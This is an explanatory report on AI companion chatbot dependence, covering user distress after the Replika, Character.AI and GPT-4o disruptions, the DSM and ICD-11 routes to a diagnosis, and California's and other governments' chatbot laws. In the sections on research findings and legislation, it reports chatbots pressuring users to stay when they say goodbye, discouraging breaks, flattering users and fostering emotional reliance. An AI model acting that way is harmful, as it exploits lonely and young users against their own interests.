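| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold and total posts fourfold, so the negative share rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. The team found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update that June, so ordinary complaints about updates are unlikely to explain the increase.

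Some users were plainly suffering. *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes one who was "literally crying" after a last loving conversation, and another who compared the change to a partner getting a "lobotomy". Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The negative share stayed above its old level almost every day until the end of February, when the data stop. The reaction on the forums therefore lasted at least three and a half weeks, but De Freitas and colleagues did not follow individuals, so nobody knows how long a typical user was upset. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February have their old companions back.

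Vasiliu describes the grief, anger and distress as "withdrawal-like". One difficulty is that Replika still worked, and users could talk to it for as long as they liked. People on the free version, who had never had erotic roleplay, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Users who could not control their erotic roleplay may still have experienced withdrawal, since they did lose that activity.

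Money mattered too, as five times as many posts mentioned refunds as contained mental health terms. But many people were sad without using those terms. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had labelled as sad and found that in 40 of them, the user linked the sadness to losing their Replika altogether.

In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine different updates and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. The average was 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion only became better at language, and 40 if it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Users keep their access in that last scenario, so withdrawal can't explain the mourning, but jealousy or the loss of a special relationship can. People may react differently to a real update than to an imaginary one.

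### Character.AI outages

An outage is a better test of withdrawal in one respect, because the whole service disappears and then comes back unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied posts on the Character.AI subreddit during several outages. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the subreddit normally gets about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June 2025, it got roughly 1,000 an hour, more than 30 times the average.

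AISI also found people describing anxiety, depression and restlessness, as well as lost sleep and neglected responsibilities. It reports such symptoms in "large numbers" of posts in the main text of its report, but only among "some" users in the summary. It doesn't state how long the symptoms lasted or how many posts described them, so readers can't tell whether the posts came from one user in ten or one in 10,000.

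The jump in posting is weak evidence by itself. When a popular service fails, people go online to ask whether it is down for everyone, and Character.AI's users also had more free time to post because they couldn't use the service. A comparison with outages at a music service or an online game would show how much of the reaction is normal. The descriptions of restlessness and lost sleep are more interesting, because grief is a less natural response to an outage that will probably end by morning.

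Character.AI could learn more from its own logs. If users with signs of lost control chatted far more than usual after an outage, while equally heavy users without those signs did not, a plausible explanation would be that craving had built up during the outage. A rise among all users would be weaker evidence of craving, since anyone interrupted in the middle of a story may want to finish it.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

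GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to the older model. After protests, the company restored it within days as an option for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days of the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 per cent did both. One person was in "full grief mode" and wished for a chance to say goodbye. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal a huge blow. The posts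 came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of how the campaigners felt than of how ChatGPT users felt as a whole.

Some users were angry that they could no longer choose their model. Posts that mentioned this loss were almost twice as likely as other posts to refer to users' rights (28 versus 15 per cent), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. Resentment at OpenAI's decision and sadness over a lost companion therefore seem to be partly separate reactions.

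Many people complained about the effect on their work, so *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is too simple when it suggests interpreting the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over a lost bond and an English-speaking user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

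It is unclear how long the distress lasted. Lai's data end after nine days, by which time the model was back. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, so the campaign went on for months. But the number of posts measures protest rather than suffering, and people can keep campaigning long after they have stopped being upset.

### Nineteen disruptions compared

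Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a common pattern in 19 such events. They analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Automatic classifiers labelled posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The team estimated how far each measure jumped on the day of the event, after allowing for its earlier trend and for changes on three unrelated forums (about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa).

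After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent. If 50 posts in 1,000 had expressed anxiety before, about 55 would do so afterwards. The odds rose by about 6 per cent for stress and 12 per cent for suicidal expression, though the plausible range for suicidal expression includes no change. Stress then declined at a rate that would cancel out the initial rise after about 15 days. These averages can include people who recovered in an afternoon and others who were still distressed months later.

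The effects depended on what users lost. Some events removed a way of relating to the companion, for instance by withdrawing a model or banning romance. Others affected only convenience or quality, as when an app disappeared from iPhones but still worked on the web. The increase in the odds of loneliness was 35 per cent larger after the first kind of event, and the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 per cent larger. If users were mainly annoyed at poor service, the two kinds of event should have had more similar effects.

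Do and colleagues measured what communities wrote rather than how individuals felt. The people who post after a shutdown may be different from those who post on a normal day, and a classifier may label "this update is killing me" as a literal statement. Unless an event cut off access completely, the team generally included it only if users had reacted badly, which makes the average reaction look stronger than it would across all updates.

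### Withdrawal, grief or anger?

A person who loses access to a chatbot may be sleepless, tearful and unable to think about anything else. All three explanations can account for this, and more than one may be true of the same person, but they differ in what they predict will happen next.

| | Withdrawal | Grief | Anger at losing a paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person misses | The activity, or the feeling it gives | One particular character | What they paid for, or the right to choose |
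| A different chatbot that is just as warm | Brings quick relief | Helps little | Helps if it is as good and costs no more |
| The old character, rebuilt elsewhere | Brings relief | Brings relief if it seems to be the same character | Helps if it costs nothing extra |
| A refund | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Helps a good deal |
| Likely course | Worst in the first days, then fades | Returns in waves when something brings back a memory | Fades once the company makes amends |

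When a chatbot is removed or changed, some users' reactions look more like grief than withdrawal. A smoker who can't get her usual brand will normally buy another, because she needs nicotine. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, many of the users who protested did not want GPT-5, which ChatGPT still offered. One told OpenAI that without GPT-4o, a companion named Rui was no longer Rui. Lai found few people who talked of moving to another service. In the teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user said of an altered character, "For me, the character was dead."

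However, users described GPT-5 as colder. If people get hooked on a chatbot's warmth, offering them GPT-5 may be like offering a drinker alcohol-free beer, and their refusal would prove little. A fair test needs a substitute that is as warm as the old chatbot but has a different personality.

People's behaviour after a loss is also informative. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion in just over a year. After an update made the companion distant, the user felt rejected and grieved, then stopped using it. A person in withdrawal would be more likely to go back or look for a replacement.

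Anger at a company can't explain the distress of people who leave by choice. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a teenager who had quit Character.AI and wrote on the forum, "I feel like I abandoned them." That sounds like guilt about leaving someone rather than a craving to chat, but the researchers counted it as withdrawal. They also counted teenagers' distress over changes to the site, which could belong in any column of the table.

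Questionnaires can distinguish disappointment from mourning if they ask about each, rather than only how upset people are. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika (75 out of 100 for each), but to mourn Replika more. They rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika and 75 for a pet.

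OpenAI's two weeks' notice in February 2026 would have given researchers time to do this properly. They could have recruited regular GPT-4o users before the shutdown and asked them every evening for three months about their sleep, urge to chat, longing for a particular character and anger at OpenAI. They could then have randomly offered some people an equally warm chatbot with a new personality, others their old character rebuilt from saved conversations, and others a refund. OpenAI was removing the model anyway, so the researchers would not have had to take it from anyone.

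The result would matter for a diagnosis because the American Psychiatric Association does not count expectable grief as a disorder, and psychiatrists would have to decide whether losing a chatbot companion is similar enough to a death. But some users could still be addicted even if nearly all the distress proved to be grief, since the WHO's criteria for gaming disorder do not require withdrawal. Hanna tried to leave four times and kept reinstalling her app while it was working normally, which tells us more about whether she is addicted than her reaction to an outage would.

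## How a diagnosis is adopted and what has been done without one

Anyone can ask the American Psychiatric Association to add AI chatbot addiction to its manual, the DSM. The Association used to revise the whole manual at irregular intervals, which kept new findings out for years. It now makes changes on a rolling basis as the science advances, according to its *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*. The WHO also accepts outside proposals for ICD-11. For either manual, supporting a proposal with evidence is much harder than submitting one.

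### What the American Psychiatric Association asks for

A substantial proposal goes through four stages:

1. The proposer fills in a structured form with the reasons for the change and the supporting data.
2. A steering committee, whose members the Association has vetted for conflicts of interest, decides whether the evidence is sufficient.
3. If it is, the Association posts the proposal for public comment.
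4. The committee sends its recommendation and a summary of the comments to the Board of Trustees for approval.

The Association wants evidence on validity, reliability and clinical utility, and wants the proposer to consider possible harm. Validity means the diagnosis describes a real condition that existing diagnoses do not already cover. The case for chatbot addiction is weakest on validity, because nobody has followed a large group of patients to see whether their compulsive use continues after their depression or loneliness eases.

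Reliability means that two clinicians who see the same patient reach the same diagnosis. It is easy to overestimate for a rare condition. Suppose two psychiatrists separately interview the same 100 chatbot users and each diagnoses five of them with an addiction, but only two people are on both lists. The psychiatrists agree about 94 of the 100 users, which sounds excellent. But because both say "no" to nearly everyone, they would agree about 90.5 of them by chance. Kappa, the measure of agreement that Shen and colleagues' coders used in a slightly different form, corrects for this:

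kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

That is poor agreement for a diagnosis that could affect someone's treatment. The Reddit coders scored .78, but they were labelling posts, not diagnosing patients.

A diagnosis has clinical utility if it helps a clinician choose a treatment or predict the patient's outcome. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use. For now, a new diagnosis would mostly lead to treatments borrowed from other addictions, which clinicians can already offer.

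A more realistic first step would be to list chatbot addiction in the manual's section for conditions that need further research. The Association listed a form of prolonged grief there in 2013 and made prolonged grief disorder a full diagnosis in 2022. Internet gaming disorder was also listed in 2013 and is still in that section.

The manual may also change before anyone has gathered the evidence. Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible* reports that the Association wants to focus more on biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of illness. Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* says the new edition would also take more account of social and economic causes, and that specialists do not know when it will appear. Chatbot addiction would be hard to establish with biomarkers, since brain researchers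 have so far only compared groups of users. A greater focus on social causes might suit it better, because loneliness matters in so many cases.

### How the WHO changes its classification

To propose a new disease for ICD-11, a proposer uses an online platform and, according to the WHO help page, must place the disease under an existing entry, as its "child". Chatbot addiction would most naturally go under disorders due to addictive behaviours, next to gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Two advisory committees then review the proposal, one on classification and statistics and one on medicine and science, according to *Application Processes for International Classification of Disease (ICD)-11 Update and Revision Proposals*.

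According to slides for a US advisory committee on health statistics, NCVHS (2023), the WHO makes minor changes every year but adds new code categories only about every five years, because new categories disrupt the statistics. The scientific committee made recommendations on 56 proposals in 2023, about twice as many as before. Even a strong proposal could therefore wait several years.

Countries also adopt the classification at their own pace. Dx Revision Watch's *World Health Assembly adopts ICD-11* explains that the United States still uses ICD-10-CM, a federally maintained, modified version of the previous edition. The DSM also uses ICD-10-CM codes. A new entry in ICD-11 would therefore not automatically give American doctors a billing code.

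### What the two organisations said about chatbots in 2026

In January 2026, more than 30 experts met at an online workshop that Delft University of Technology organised with WHO's support. According to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), they recommended treating generative AI use as "a public mental health concern" and monitoring long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. The recommendations do not include a new diagnosis, and they did not come from the committees that decide what goes into ICD-11.

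In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026), 80 per cent of respondents were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. The association's later summary, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), reports that 40 per cent considered AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies, while 38 per cent said AI would make professionals more effective. These answers are about AI in psychiatric care, so they don't show whether psychiatrists would support a diagnosis of chatbot addiction.

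### How gaming disorder became a diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder for further study in DSM-5 in 2013. The WHO held expert meetings on the subject from 2014 and then put gaming disorder into the draft of ICD-11.

In 2017, Espen Aarseth and more than twenty colleagues published an open letter in the *Journal of Behavioral Addictions* opposing the draft proposal. Their main scientific objections were that the research was of low quality, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms or how to assess them. They also feared that a premature diagnosis would feed a moral panic, stigmatise millions of healthy players, and lock researchers into confirming a disorder they had already assumed. In 2018 another group, led by Antonius van Rooij, called the scientific basis weak and urged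 the WHO to err on the side of caution.

Supporters replied that clinicians were already seeing people who could not stop playing and needed help. The encyclopedia article *ICD 11* summarises two of the replies. Király and Demetrovics accepted that there was a moral panic about gamers, but said that a formal diagnosis had not caused it. They also did not expect a diagnosis to keep research from changing, because the WHO regularly revises its classification. Rumpf and colleagues pointed out that stigma is a risk with other diagnoses too. They agreed that gaming might be a way of coping with an underlying disorder, but did not think this ruled out a diagnosis, since many patients have two disorders.

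Kardefelt-Winther and Billieux co-wrote the strict 2017 definition of behavioural addiction, but they disagreed about gaming. Kardefelt-Winther signed the letter against the proposed diagnosis, while Billieux co-wrote a reply supporting it, which argued that requiring functional impairment would protect healthy players. Billieux's later opposition to "AIholic" therefore doesn't come from a general refusal to recognise addictions to technology.

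The WHO included gaming disorder in ICD-11, which it published in June 2018. Its member states adopted the classification in May 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2022, nearly nine years after the DSM listing.

It is hard to tell what recognising gaming disorder changed. England's National Health Service opened a specialist clinic for gaming in October 2019, a few months after the vote to adopt ICD-11 and more than two years before the diagnosis took effect. Publicity from the vote may have helped bring this about, but so may demand from patients already asking for treatment. Counting diagnoses can't show the effect either, because the number of people with a particular code has to rise when the code first appears. It would be better to compare how many people with serious gaming problems received effective treatment in countries that adopted ICD-11 early and in those that adopted it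 late.

The case for a chatbot diagnosis is weaker today than the case for gaming disorder was in 2018. By then, researchers had studied problem gaming for decades and several countries had treatment clinics. For chatbots, there are a few case reports, and the reported cases in Italian addiction services date from 2026. However, the WHO recognised gaming disorder without waiting for researchers to agree, even though critics said in 2017 that the evidence was too poor.

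### What a clinician can record today

Without a new entry, clinicians who use ICD-11 can already record a serious case under code 6C5Y, which covers "other specified" disorders due to addictive behaviours. The code is for conditions other than gambling and gaming disorder that fit the group's general description. The condition must be a clinically significant syndrome that develops from repeated rewarding behaviour and causes distress or interferes with the person's life.

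If Hanna, the invented paralegal, saw such a clinician at the end of her story, the clinician could use this code and write "compulsive use of a companion chatbot" beside it. If a man asked a chatbot about his mole forty times an evening because of obsessive-compulsive disorder, the clinician would record that disorder instead. If a patient has depression and has also lost control over their chatbot use, the clinician can record both.

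A residual code such as 6C5Y is poor for statistics. A health ministry that counted everyone given the code could not separate chatbot users from people with, for example, a social media problem unless somebody read the patients' notes. The code also has no criteria specific to chatbots, so two clinicians might use it for quite different patients.

ICD-11 also has a category called "hazardous gaming", which might be a model for milder cases. It covers gaming that appreciably raises the risk of harm without amounting to a disorder, and the WHO lists it separately from mental disorders. A similar entry for chatbots would let a doctor record that a teenager has begun to lose sleep because of Character.AI without diagnosing a mental illness.

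American clinicians have fewer diagnostic options. Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in the main part of the DSM, so for chatbot addiction they would have to use one of the manual's broad "other specified" or "unspecified" categories, or diagnose another condition that the patient also has.

### What a separate diagnosis would change

Insurance is the most practical argument for recognition, at least in the United States, where insurers generally want a diagnostic code before they pay. However, many people who struggle with chatbots are also depressed or anxious, and can already get therapy covered under those diagnoses. Recognition would mainly help people like Hanna, who has lost control of her use but has no other disorder. Nobody knows how many such people there are, which makes it hard to judge how useful a diagnosis would be.

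Recognition could also help research. Funders could invite studies of a named condition, and teams using the same criteria could compare their results. But a provisional listing would achieve much of this, as it did for internet gaming disorder, without anyone being told that they have an established illness.

A diagnosis could reduce stigma or add to it. Several of the Reddit users were ashamed of their habit, and a diagnosis might persuade them that they have a problem doctors know how to discuss. For Doug Kitchen, the solar farm operator who says a chatbot kept him alive, the same diagnosis could make a friendship he values look like a symptom. Rumpf and colleagues' reply about gaming is only partly reassuring. Psychiatrists accept the stigma that other diagnoses carry because those diagnoses help patients enough to justify it, and no one has yet shown that a diagnosis of chatbot addiction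 would.

Misdiagnosis is the more serious danger. If addiction is rare, even a fairly accurate questionnaire will mostly flag people who do not have it. A full interview would greatly reduce these errors, but a busy family doctor might not have time for one.

A diagnosis might also draw attention away from product design by suggesting that the problem lies with the user. A company being sued could argue that the plaintiff was already ill, and the plaintiff's lawyer could reply that the company knew its product might cause a recognised disorder. Gambling suggests that a diagnosis and regulation can coexist, since governments license casinos and restrict slot machines while clinics treat gambling disorder. Several governments have also acted on chatbots without waiting for psychiatrists to recognise a disorder.

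### California's two chatbot laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119*.

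California's second law, SB 1119, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Also called "Adam's Law", it is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can change:

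- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use is at most two hours a day.
- The chatbot sends no push notifications.
- It does not carry memories from one conversation into later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that they need to return frequently, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, flattering them excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support or telling them to hide their use. These rules cover many of the tactics and features that users complained about on Reddit, including the pressure to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found when people said goodbye.

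The time limit could greatly reduce use among the heaviest users. One teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' study reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, and the default would allow 14. But the daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on one company's app and then switch to another company's. Turning off memory may also be easy to get round, because some teenagers already type in reminders of their shared history when a character loses track of it.

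The law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, such as meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the definition is therefore likely to cover some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. For apps, it can largely rely on an age signal from the phone or app store. On the web it will need another method, and under the state's proposed rules it could not simply ask users how old they are.

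Adults gain little from the law unless a company chooses to protect everyone. Hanna is 27, so if the app established her age, she could carry on chatting until three in the morning. Letting adults do this may be right, but it means the law leaves out many of the people a diagnosis would be for.

If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets a company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The company must try to notify a parent if it knows that serious self-harm has already happened because of the conversations. These requirements are less strict than Lecher's description, in which companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

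Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes the earlier law's duties to known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but its own safeguards begin only on 1 July. As the two laws are worded, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

Public prosecutors can enforce the new law, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. Companies must assess and guard against harms including severe psychological harm that is reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child". That standard may be hard to apply to addiction, which tends to affect unusually vulnerable people, because a company could argue that a reasonable child would have stopped using the chatbot.

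On the same day, Newsom signed a law that names "addictive" features of social media, such as autoplay, and restricts them for users under 16. California did this even though neither of the main catalogues of mental disorders includes social media addiction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a ban on social media for that age group.

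### Other states, Congress and China

Legislators in 34 American states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Several states copied much of SB 243. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Washington state added limits on using "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as building romantic bonds and asking for purchases to keep a relationship going. New York and Washington require chatbots to remind users every three hours during long conversations that they are talking to AI, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

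| Measure | Status | Duties most relevant to compulsive use |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI notice and three-hourly break reminders for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 | Default time limits for under-18s; no encouraging emotional reliance |
| New York | In force since November 2025 | AI reminders every three hours |
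| Washington, HB 2225 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | AI reminders every three hours; no manipulative engagement of minors |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Modelled on SB 243 |
| US Congress, KIDS Act | Passed by the House; not law by August 2026 | Break reminders for minors after three hours |

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August. The GUARD Act, one of its bills, would ban minors from using AI companions. Another, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. If researchers also asked about failed attempts to stop using chatbots, the study could supply some of the long-term evidence that a proposal for a diagnosis needs. But the bill would also block states from passing laws on the matters it covers, which could weaken protection during the study.

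JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, recommends rules that would also help adults. The rules include a break reminder every two hours, a summary of use after each session and a ban on making it harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay. The ban would apply to Character.AI's message about "the love that we shared".

China's internet regulator came closer to treating dependence itself as the problem. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules would bar companies from designing these services to replace human contact or encourage dependence. Companies would also have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, step in when someone showed signs of addiction, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous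 use, and let them leave easily.

Requiring companies to identify addiction is more ambitious than setting a time limit, and riskier. OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment showed that an automatic system could estimate fairly well how common a rare problem is and still be wrong about most of the people it flagged. A company also has to read intimate conversations closely to judge someone's emotions. The risk is acceptable if the company only sends a gentle reminder, but much less so if it cuts off a lonely person because of a false alarm.

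### What companies have done

OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and parental controls the following month. In the October 2025 post that gave its estimate of emotional attachment, it said it had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 80 per cent in conversations showing such reliance. That estimate measures the chatbot's replies against OpenAI's own standards and does not show whether users became less dependent.

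Character.AI was already notifying users after an hour-long session. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The company adopted this measure before Adam's Law existed, and it is stronger than what the law requires.

Companies can withdraw voluntary measures as quickly as they introduce them, though. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have been "largely ineffective" at addressing harm. It also notes that outsiders lack independent, verifiable safety tests of commercial chatbots. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots and limit harm to young people.

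### Do reminders and time limits work?

Hanna chats for three hours a night, so a reminder after three hours would appear just as she was closing the app. A reminder after one hour would come while she still had time to get some sleep, but she would have to act on it, and she wants help because she finds it hard to stop.

A 2014 study by Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths (who devised the components model) provides some direct evidence from online gambling. It examined a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. About 1 per cent of the sessions that reached this point ended immediately, compared with about 0.1 per cent before the operator introduced the message. The message seems to have had an effect, but players carried on in about 99 per cent of these sessions. A chatbot reminder might work better because users have no losses to win back,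 or worse because they may be in the middle of a conversation with a chatbot they love.

Compulsory limits are stronger than reminders, but people can get round them. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen afterwards. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so the total could have hidden a fall among children. Children may also have played on their parents' accounts, and California is likely to have the same problem.

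Notices that a chatbot is not human could help a person who is starting to believe that a character is real, and a child may need to be told more than once. They are less promising for addiction, because many of the people who cannot stop already know that the chatbot is not human. For someone very isolated, being told every few hours that their only confidant is a machine might even make them feel worse. Researchers should therefore measure distress as well as time spent with the chatbot.

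California's new limits will give researchers a good opportunity. They apply to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, who are otherwise much alike. Suppose that average daily use among 17-year-olds falls from 100 minutes to 70 after July 2027, while among 18-year-olds it falls from 100 to 90. The second fall probably has other causes, such as a new app becoming popular. The estimated effect of the law is then the difference between the two:

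(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20 minutes a day

Researchers would need to include use of other chatbots, or they might mistake switching apps for cutting down. They should also ask about sleep, schoolwork and failed attempts to stop, because a fall in time spent on chatbots could come entirely from teenagers who never had a problem. Companies hold most of the necessary records, and the law keeps the audit reports confidential. From 2028, the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits, but it may not be detailed enough for this analysis.
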